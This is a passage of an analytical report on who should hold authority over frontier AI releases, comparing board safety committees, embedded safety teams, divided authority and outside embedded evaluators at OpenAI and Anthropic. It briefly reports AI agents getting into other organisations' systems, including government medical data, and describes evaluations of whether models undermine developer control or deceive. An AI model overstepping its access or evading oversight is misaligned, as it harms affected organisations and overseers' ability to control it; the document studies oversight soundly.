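The attorneys general can also sue OpenAI for breaking the agreements. Shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue on its behalf if they believe its directors are putting profit ahead of safety. Whitmer expects such a shareholder suit to have a better chance now that the company's charter contains the safety mission.

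The shareholders' route is probably the weaker of the two. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the interview, so a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. Few investors own that much, and those who do stand to gain from a successful launch. The attorneys general have no such conflict of interest, but a lawsuit would take far longer than a launch. The threat of a lawsuit is more useful before the launch, because a director who votes to ignore a warning knows that the minutes could become evidence.

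### What makes a committee more than advisory

Schuett and colleagues identify five choices in designing an AI ethics board: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They mean bodies separate from the board of directors, such as a panel of outside experts. These bodies usually cannot force the directors to do anything. A committee of directors is in a stronger position if the board has delegated some of its power over management to the committee.

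The committee's responsibilities determine how involved it is in release decisions. It could advise the directors, interpret the company's ethical principles or review how the company manages risk, and still have no say over any particular model. It would be much more involved if it helped with risk assessments or oversaw individual releases. It could also receive reports from whistleblowers, which could alert it to a danger that management has left out of its briefing, but would not give it power to block a release.

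An outside body needs a contract to make its refusals binding on the company, while a committee of directors can rely on the board's authority over management. OpenAI's SSC has both a contract and board authority, so if one proved weak in a dispute, the committee could fall back on the other.

Membership rules affect how long a committee can stay independent. Schuett and colleagues would let members choose their own successors, because a company that makes the appointments can gradually change the board's direction. They would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaching the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. A similar removal rule would give the SSC's members some protection from the Foundation's board.

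Most of the ethics boards in their comparison had 10 to 20 members, while the SSC had four in late 2025. A small committee can meet at short notice and agree quickly, but one member with a conflict of interest has more influence in a group of four than in one of twenty.

The most important choice about a committee's decision-making is whether its refusal binds the company. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board that could make binding decisions, and its decisions concerned users' posts. A committee also needs the right to call its own meetings. If it can meet only when the company asks, management can prevent an objection by scheduling the next meeting after the launch.

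A committee whose decisions are not binding can still put pressure on a company by publishing its advice or by resigning. Both methods depend on publicity, and a company in a hurry may decide to accept a week of bad headlines. Members who resign also lose the chance to object to the next release.

A committee without resources may not know when to use its authority, although resources do not themselves give it any. Meta's Oversight Board had a budget of $20 million a year. Axon's ethics board, whose members resigned over the Taser drones, officially met only twice a year, although an outside organisation, the Policing Project, provided it with staff and research.

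### Whether directors share management's interests

A director can be independent of the chief executive but not of the investors. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms in a typical startup take board seats in return for their money and often control the board, which lets them hire and dismiss senior managers. A safety committee of directors from these firms could stand up to a reckless chief executive, but might agree with one who wanted to launch early because the company needed revenue.

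OpenAI's arrangement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, but a two-thirds vote of the other investors can also remove one, according to the discussion in 80,000 Hours. In late 2025, three of the SSC's four members also sat on the company's board. Investors who disliked a delay could therefore threaten to remove those three from the company's board, but not from the Foundation's board or the SSC. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, which will add many investors with an interest in on-time launches.

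The best answer to this objection is to appoint people who gain nothing from a release. Kolter and Christiano have no seat on the company's board, and Christiano has stated that he owns no OpenAI equity. The members must also know enough to recognise a danger, because an independent director who cannot judge a test result may rely on the executives who want the release. Campbell testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

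Whitmer thought much would depend on the individuals, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether they would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. There is now some evidence that they do. In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held back a release, but he testified the following May that it had requested two delays. Directors who always shared management's interests would have had no reason to request them.

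### What Kolter and Christiano say the committee is for

Kolter sees the committee's work as covering every kind of safety and security problem that widely used AI systems raise, not only threats to humanity's survival (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Associated Press). His examples included an AI agent that leaks data after reading malicious text online, the theft of model weights, AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and harm to users' mental health.

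On Kolter's reading, the committee could delay a chatbot that encourages unhealthy dependence even if it had no dangerous scientific knowledge. The *Preparedness Framework* would not require that delay, because it covers only a few catastrophic dangers. The California agreement supports Kolter's reading, since it lets the committee halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

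Christiano is more concerned with what could happen inside the company. In the statement, Christiano warns that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without human help, and that the resulting acceleration could make people permanently lose control of them, and puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The statement describes the SSC's role as overseeing how OpenAI manages risk, and includes slowing development as one option for developers.

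Their accounts are compatible, but they call for different powers. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can ask the company to delay releases until it has taken certain precautions. A delay would help with most of Kolter's examples, but it might do nothing about Christiano's main fear, because a company could lose control of a model it had never released. The committee can also demand other precautions, which might include limits on training or internal use. But the agreement is explicit only about halting releases, so an attempt to stop a training run would be more open to dispute.

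In the statement, Christiano neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asks the rest of the world to judge every AI developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Christiano also argues that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The OpenAI Foundation welcomed Christiano as someone prepared to "challenge prevailing assumptions".

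### What part-time directors would need

SSC members have other jobs, while the people who bring them a model have often worked on it for months. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that leaving the work to four volunteer directors without staff would be "a big failure mode". Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, especially if it could hire staff.

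Full-time members would understand the company better, but Schuett and colleagues expect qualified people to be hard to find, since few have the expertise and most of those have other commitments. Someone who works full time for the committee might also come to depend on the salary. Keeping directors part-time and giving them full-time help is more practical.

Suppose the committee reads in a summary that a model gave novices "no significant help" with growing a virus. A director with an hour to prepare would probably accept this. The committee's own analyst could open the full results and find that only eight people took part, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The committee could then ask for a bigger trial before approving the release. A permanent analyst would be freer to point out such a problem than one on loan from the company.

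The committee would also benefit from its own lawyer. If managers argued that a decision was commercial and did not concern safety, the company's lawyers would be advising one side of the dispute. Independent counsel could tell the directors whether their right of approval covered the decision, and could draft an order naming the model, the prohibited uses and the evidence needed to lift the order. Such a precise order would make it harder for managers to release the same model under another name or declare the problem solved.

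Direct access to test results would reduce management's control over what the directors see. Kolter can see the information the company's board receives about safety decisions, but that information may already have passed through several managers. The Foundation's agreement with the company also provides access to employees, which the committee could use to talk to testers without their managers present and to receive test results at the same time as the chief executive.

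Schuett and colleagues also suggest that board members attend some of the technical teams' meetings, or invite safety engineers to their own. Directors could then hear doubts that nobody had put in a report. But Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's checks. A committee with a few analysts could not make up for that, so the company would have to make clear that its testers remain responsible for finding the dangers.

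## The case for an embedded safety team

Supporters' first argument for embedded teams is that testers learn of a problem earliest, understand it best, and can help to fix it before the company sets a release date. In the example above, the testers who ran the eight-person virus trial would have known it was too small before anyone wrote a summary for the directors, and they could have started recruiting more people the same week. A committee that hears of the problem at the end can do little except accept or refuse the model.

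### Finding problems while they are cheap to fix

Suppose testers notice halfway through training that a model is becoming good at giving advice on chemical weapons. Their colleagues can remove the relevant papers from the remaining training data, teach the model to refuse such questions and test it again. This might take a few weeks. If the testers notice only after the model is finished, the company may have to rely on a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and some users will find ways around it. If they notice in the last week before launch, there may not be time to add even a filter.

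In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit an AI product throughout its development and compare it with the company's published ethical principles. Outside auditors can usually study only what a finished product does, because companies often protect training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. Employees can examine both and work on a fault with the people who built the product.

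Some of the proposed methods come from older industries. Aerospace engineers try to prevent failures by listing the ways a design could fail and the effects of each. In the United States, makers of certain medical devices must keep a file that documents the design, the tests and every later change. Such records would make it hard for a manager at an AI company to claim that nobody had mentioned a danger, and would let outside auditors check the work later. But this was a proposal, not a study of companies that had tried it. The audit team would also only inform a decision to abandon a product, which someone else would make.

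In practice, testers inside a company often start late. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming (attacking an AI system to expose its weaknesses). Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. Problems found at that stage could require expensive rework, which managers resisted. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. Testers inside the company can start early only if managers involve them early.

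### Why an uninformed committee tends to approve

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why the right to decide can be of little use to someone who knows little. In its model, a superior has the formal right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate investigates them. At first neither can tell the projects apart, but both know that some would turn out very badly. Each then puts effort into learning more, and either may fail.

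A superior who learns the facts picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because she would do worse by choosing blindly and his favourite will probably suit her at least in part. He then has the real authority, although she could have overruled him.

If, for example, the superior has a 20% chance of learning the facts and the subordinate has a 90% chance, the superior makes the choice herself 20% of the time. The subordinate's proposal goes through 72% of the time, which is 90% of the remaining 80%. In the other 8% of cases, neither knows enough to act.

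A board safety committee might receive a ten-page summary of a model's safety tests on Tuesday and have to decide on Thursday whether to approve its release. The summary recommends releasing the model with a filter on biology questions. The directors can refuse, but they will probably approve because they cannot tell whether the testers tried the most effective attacks or whether a different safeguard would have worked better.

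Directors are more likely to approve a release because they oversee many things, which leaves them little time for each, and because the decision is urgent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior spends less time checking a proposal if the product will soon be obsolete, because checking uses up part of its short life. AI companies replace their models within months. Aghion and Tirole also mention company directors who wait for the documents before they get involved and are then usually forced to approve the annual report.

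This is a strong argument against a committee that depends on summaries, but a weaker one for embedded teams. Such a committee loses real authority to whoever writes the proposal. If executives write it, the testers may have no more influence than before. The testers benefit only if their findings reach the people who decide, or if they can decide themselves.

The argument also depends on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that the superior prefers a flawed project to no project. That may not hold for safety, because a safety committee can reasonably prefer no release to a dangerous one. In a footnote, they describe a superior who knows that one of the plausible projects would do harm. She can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that rules it out. A committee whose approval is required could likewise demand the full test results, but it would still have to know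 which dangers to ask about.

Their theory more clearly supports letting testers make some decisions themselves. A subordinate puts more effort into investigating when nobody can overrule him, because what he learns will then affect the outcome. If his goals differ widely from his superior's, he may also tell her less while she can overrule him, since a better-informed superior is more likely to reject his proposal. Likewise, testers who expect executives to dismiss a warning have less reason to spend a month looking for the next problem. But giving testers the decision means executives lose control over it, which could do harm if the testers are too cautious or wrong.

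### How staff inside companies gain and lose influence

Several researchers have interviewed technology workers who work on "responsible AI", which aims to make AI products fair, transparent and safe. Most of this research concerns problems such as bias and privacy. Teams that test for catastrophic risks may have more influence, because their companies' policies attach consequences to the test results, but they face similar pressure to launch.

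In late 2019, many responsible-AI workers had no team. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers outside their official jobs. Most commonly, their organisations acted only when the press or regulators pressured them. Some workers took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

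Information sometimes gave these workers influence that their position did not. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. But another volunteer, a data scientist who saw ethical problems, could not get managers to listen, and more senior people made the decisions.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that ethics staff similarly depended on persuasion. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted advice that would delay a launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model. When teams asked during early design, the ethics staff could still change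 the project's direction, and the staff remembered these reviews as good experiences.

One interviewee, whom the researchers call Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." This approach works well for a flaw that also annoys customers, but it would work badly for a model that is very good at finding security holes in software, because that ability makes the model both more valuable and more dangerous.

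Influence that rests on personal relationships is easy to lose. One intern had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams, and ethics staff had to rebuild the contacts they relied on. Other ethics staff may have had few contacts to begin with. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but an ethics team can hardly influence a launch if the product manager in charge does not know the team exists.

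Recent research is somewhat more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts improvised much of the work. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialised jobs, routine tests and internal oversight boards, and some companies now check that products meet risk thresholds before they go into use.

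Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Many describe leaders who push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The count covers all six years, so it cannot show whether the problem has shrunk. Most studies rely on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what staff experience than of which arrangement would give staff more power.

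Better tools may not help much if developers do not want to use them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers who joined a technology organisation to improve its templates, checklists and audits. They found that the more pressing problem was resistance from the staff who were supposed to use them.

Being close to the developers can also make testers less effective. One of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places. Another recalled that, on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defending engineers win to avoid trouble later. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. The tester who described that project said red teams are usually outnumbered in a company's internal tests and feel social pressure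 throughout.

### Two outside bodies that failed

Supporters of embedded teams can point to two outside bodies that failed in public, one at Google and one at Axon.

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. Employees objected to some of the members, above all Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. One of the other members withdrew. As Schuett and colleagues recount, Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed any products.

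The council's failure therefore shows how easily a company can close a body it created, but not how well outsiders judge AI systems. Google's employees had more power over the company than the council did, although they used it against the people who were supposed to provide oversight.

Axon's ethics board lasted three years. When the company asked it about a limited trial of Taser-carrying drones for police, a majority of members voted against the trial. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Just over a week later, Axon announced that it would develop Taser-carrying drones to stop school shootings. It had not consulted the board on this much broader plan.

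Axon paused the project within days, as nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The threat of a public walkout may have persuaded the company after the members' vote had failed to, but the announcement had also caused an outcry outside the company, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The members could use this power only once, because using it meant leaving the board. In late 2022 Axon set up a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

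An engineer working on Axon's drones would have known about the plan to put them in schools before the ethics board did. This probably wouldn't have changed much. Axon's managers already knew what the board thought of a more cautious version, and they went ahead because nothing obliged them to follow its advice. They could have ignored an embedded team with the same advisory role just as easily.

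### Can employees refuse their managers?

The most obvious objection to embedded teams is that the people who want to launch a product control the testers' pay and careers. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a product launch. Another interviewee, called Dave in the study, had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower one day, with no protection.

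Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the internal audit proposal by Raji and colleagues. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. A tester who remembers the case might well hesitate to challenge a launch.

Supporters of embedded teams reply that a company can make refusing a release take less courage, for example by writing down the release conditions before testing. A company might decide in January that it will not release a model that gives usable weapons advice in more than one of every 1,000 attempted attacks. If testers find four per 1,000 in June, they only have to report the number. A manager who still wants to launch must then break the rule or openly change it.

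Engineers often want such a number. When ethics staff introduced tools for measuring fairness, according to Ali and colleagues, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The staff often had no answer. A tester in the study by Ren and colleagues had an outside standard. She worked on an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, and its early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. The product director was unhappy, but arguing with the testers would not have got the app into the store.

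Written thresholds help most with dangers that people have foreseen and can measure. They are less useful when a tester notices something strange that no rule covers. They also make measurement more important, so managers who cannot change a threshold may pressure the people who do the measuring.

For this reason, supporters also want testers to have a separate reporting line. If the head of testing works for the head of product, they must ask for a delay from the person whose targets depend on the launch. Reporting to a chief risk officer or a board committee lets them ask someone with less at stake. The testers can still sit beside the developers and hear about problems early.

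NVIDIA's safety framework gives its risk management teams the power to intervene in development timelines and launches. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this provision, found no mention in the framework of internal auditors, outside auditors or a board risk committee, so it is unclear who would notice if executives overruled the teams.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a team inside each leading AI company with an employee's access, independent funding and the authority to halt a defined set of actions. Anthropic has said that it will give independent evaluators the access of an employee, an arrangement modeled on bank supervision. The paper objects that bank supervisors have more than access, since a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, and supervisors can move from a question to a warning and then to an order. Independently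 funded team members would no longer be employees in the usual sense, but they would keep the early knowledge that makes an embedded team attractive.

The last reply is to protect people who object. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how an AI company should organise this work. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. They counted whistleblower protection as part of this, because a right to object is little use to someone who expects to lose their job for using it.

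A committee could also help staff raise safety concerns. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. The engineer could tell an ethics board, which could take the matter to the directors. The engineer could share confidential details more easily with the board than with a journalist, which matters if publicising the flaw would be dangerous. The engineer would have to trust the board, and the board would need someone who knows how to handle such a case.

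Rules against dismissal do not protect employees from other harm to their careers. Ali and colleagues found that companies tended to judge staff on measures such as revenue and user numbers, so someone who delayed a launch could miss a promotion without anyone intending to punish them. To prevent this, a company would have to treat finding a serious flaw as good work, even when it delays a launch. A review by Deng and colleagues offers a modest precedent, having found that some employers now count good documentation of model tests towards an employee's performance targets.

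## The case for dividing the authority or moving it outside

A board committee has the power to refuse management, but it may never hear of a danger. A safety team inside the company may know of the danger and still be afraid to refuse. Some people would therefore divide safety authority between several bodies, so that one failure does not let a dangerous model through. Others doubt that any arrangement inside a company is enough, because the whole company has a stake in the launch. They want outsiders to check the decision or make it themselves.

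### Builders, checkers and auditors

Many banks and other large companies divide risk management into "three lines of defence". The people who build a product are the first line and handle its risks daily. Risk specialists and lawyers are the second line, and they advise the builders and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors are the third line. They examine the work of both groups and report to the board of directors instead of to management.

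*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes how AI companies could adopt the scheme. The builders would include the research leads in charge of individual models, and the chief technology officer or chief scientist would be ultimately responsible. A risk team under a chief risk officer would check their work. When Schuett wrote, labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind did not appear to use the scheme, and labs of their size usually had no internal auditors.

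Suppose a research lead reports that a new model has passed its tests for biological weapons advice. The risk team asks whether anyone tried the questions in languages other than English, and the lead promises to find out. Six months later an auditor reviews the last ten releases and finds that for four of them, nobody ran the extra tests the risk team had asked for. The auditor tells the board, which until then knew only that all ten models had passed.

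Schuett argues that part-time directors, who depend on executives for information, need an independent ally inside the company, and that internal auditors can fill this role. He would also use outside auditors, though they may lack context and see the company only at one moment.

An embedded safety team fits awkwardly into this scheme because it both builds and tests safeguards. Schuett notes that technical safety teams could serve as checkers but rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk, and suggests that companies generally avoid giving them that role. Engineers who spent three months building a filter against dangerous questions are also not the best people to judge whether it works.

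The scheme spreads knowledge more than power. It gives none of the three groups a veto over a release, so the board still has to act on what the auditors tell it. In other industries, people often complain that internal auditors step in too late or side with the managers they are supposed to examine.

There is also little evidence that the scheme reduces risk. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no good study of its effectiveness. The closest evidence covers only auditing. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and managers may misjudge risk.

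Critics have explained how the scheme can fail. Checkers may work so closely with the people who earn the profits that they adopt their attitude to risk, or they may lack the skill to challenge them. They may also see only what the builders choose to show them, without realising it. When three groups share responsibility for a danger, each can assume that another has dealt with it.

### NASA's technical authority

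After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA tried a stronger division, giving engineers outside a project power over its technical requirements. *Columbia* had broken up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. The accident investigation board objected that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and costs could also grant waivers, which allowed a shuttle to fly without meeting every technical requirement. A manager behind schedule could therefore waive the requirement causing the delay.

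In August 2003 the board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the requirements, decide on all waivers and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer in early 2005. The chief engineer delegated decisions to senior experts, each responsible for a particular system or branch of engineering. Within about a year, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA moved most of this authority to the engineering departments of its field centres. This put the engineers closer to the projects they judged, but their funding still came from outside those projects, and they could appeal against a project manager's decision as far as the administrator.

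The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA was deciding whether to launch the shuttle *Discovery*. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared it not ready because parts of the fuel tank could still shed foam. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a long delay would crowd the remaining flights together. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, since they agreed that the crew could take refuge on the station. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned safely.

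The separation did part of what the accident board had hoped for. Two senior officials refused on the record, and the head of the agency had to take public responsibility for the launch. But the two officials did not have a veto. The safe return doesn't show who was right, since a flight with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster will usually end well.

An AI company could copy the arrangement by letting a technical chief refuse a release and allowing only the chief executive to override the refusal, in writing and with reasons. This would be a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the chief executive can proceed even if that group says nothing. It would still leave the final decision with the person under the most pressure to launch, unless the board held the power to override instead.

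### How much a second chance to refuse adds

An invented example shows what a company could gain by giving both a team and a committee the power to stop a release. Suppose 100 planned releases each have a serious flaw, and the embedded safety team detects 80 of them.

If only the board committee can stop a release, it has to hear about a flaw before it can act. If half of the team's findings reach the committee, and it stops every release with a flaw it hears about, it stops 40 of the 100 releases.

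If the team alone can stop a release, no information is lost on the way to the directors, but the team has to stand up to its managers. If it does so 60% of the time, it stops 48 releases.

Now let the team refuse, and let the committee stop a release when the team hasn't. The team again stops 48, which leaves 32 flaws that it found but did not act on. If half of those findings reach the committee, it stops another 16, and the total rises to 64. In general, the share of flawed releases that the company stops is

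*d* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*],

where *d* is the share of flaws the team detects, *r* is the share of detected flaws over which it refuses, and *c* is the share of its other findings that reach the committee. Here that is 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.64.

The calculation optimistically assumes that a team afraid to refuse is still as willing as ever to tell the directors. An engineer who keeps quiet because a vice-president wants the launch probably won't write to the board either. If the pressure that prevents a refusal also cuts these reports from one in two to one in ten, adding the committee stops only about three more releases, and the total falls to 51.

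It could recover the gain by sending every test result to the committee automatically, rather than leaving the choice to the engineer. The two bodies together would then stop all 80 flawed releases that the team detected. Encouraging the team to be braver would help much less. If only one report in ten reached the committee, raising the team's refusal rate from 60% to 70% would bring the total only to 58.

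Dividing authority can also block more sound releases, which these figures don't count. Suppose the team raises false alarms about 10 of every 100 sound releases, and both bodies treat false alarms like real ones. The committee alone would wrongly stop five, the team alone six, and the two together eight. A committee with time to investigate might clear some of these releases, but only after delaying them.

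Neither body can act on the 20 flaws that the team never finds. To find them, a company needs testers who look in different places, which is one argument for bringing in outsiders.

### Whether a company should decide at all

A safety team and a board committee in the same company may both worry about losing customers to a competitor. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised the decision but called it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one to make it.

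Jackson's main argument is that companies that are behind have a strong incentive to release models a careful company would hold back, even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions. The company with the best model on the market earns more, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to move to Anthropic. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI has earned the public's trust. Its agents had repeatedly got into other organisations' systems, and after they accessed Australian government medical data, the company seemingly took weeks to tell officials. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

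Leaders of AI companies have also asked for outside control, though they rarely go as far as Jackson. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. In a television interview in November 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions, and called for regulation.

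How much control a law gives a government over AI releases depends on its details. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in the US Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Releases would therefore have gone ahead by default, and officials would have needed strong evidence, quickly, about a model that its developer understood better than they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

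A licensing rule would put the burden on the developer instead, so that an unanswered question would hold the model back.

Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation organisation METR, takes a middle position in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks companies should keep slowing down on their own when they need to, but that reducing the risk of losing control of AI for good will probably take shared technical standards for every company, including those in other countries. Such standards would weaken the excuse that a less careful competitor will release the same thing anyway.

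### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No government makes release decisions for the leading American companies, but two of them have let outside assessors work in their offices since October 2026. Amodei proposed the idea in September, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

The argument for bringing outside testers into the company resembles the argument for embedded safety teams. These testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some risks depend on the developer's procedures,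 such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which nobody can test by questioning the finished model.

Anthropic began with METR. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some details would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

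OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November it named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and each has its own assignment:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out, they will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the company's control over them, whether tests or internal use reveal such attempts, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.
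- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It chooses its own priorities within that run. The two also plan a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. It can read the models' unedited reasoning, and it takes no payment from OpenAI.
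- **Goodfire**, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but considers it well short of what Altman promised. Transluce similarly describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

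One of the main restrictions is on conversations with staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees are the people who tell assessors what they have missed. She also noted that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

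Publication is restricted as well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it cannot publish findings about a model before its release.

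None of these assessors is known to have the power to block a release, though they have the right to inspect and, within limits, to publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warned in September 2026 that such programmes "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive Transluce's unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This combines an assessor's inside knowledge with the committee's authority to halt a release, and it bypasses managers who might otherwise soften a warning. But the pilot ends after six weeks, and its terms don't require OpenAI to wait for the report before a launch.

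The assessors' independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it, that METR has too few people for the task, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

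Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but friendships are harder to regulate, and the few people who can assess these models tend to know each other. It is easier to judge whether METR is too friendly to AI companies from its publications than from its staff's friendships.

### What METR found at Anthropic

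METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside assessor can learn with different amounts of access. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and imprecise, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

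In a new report in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They did not yet have employee-like access and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

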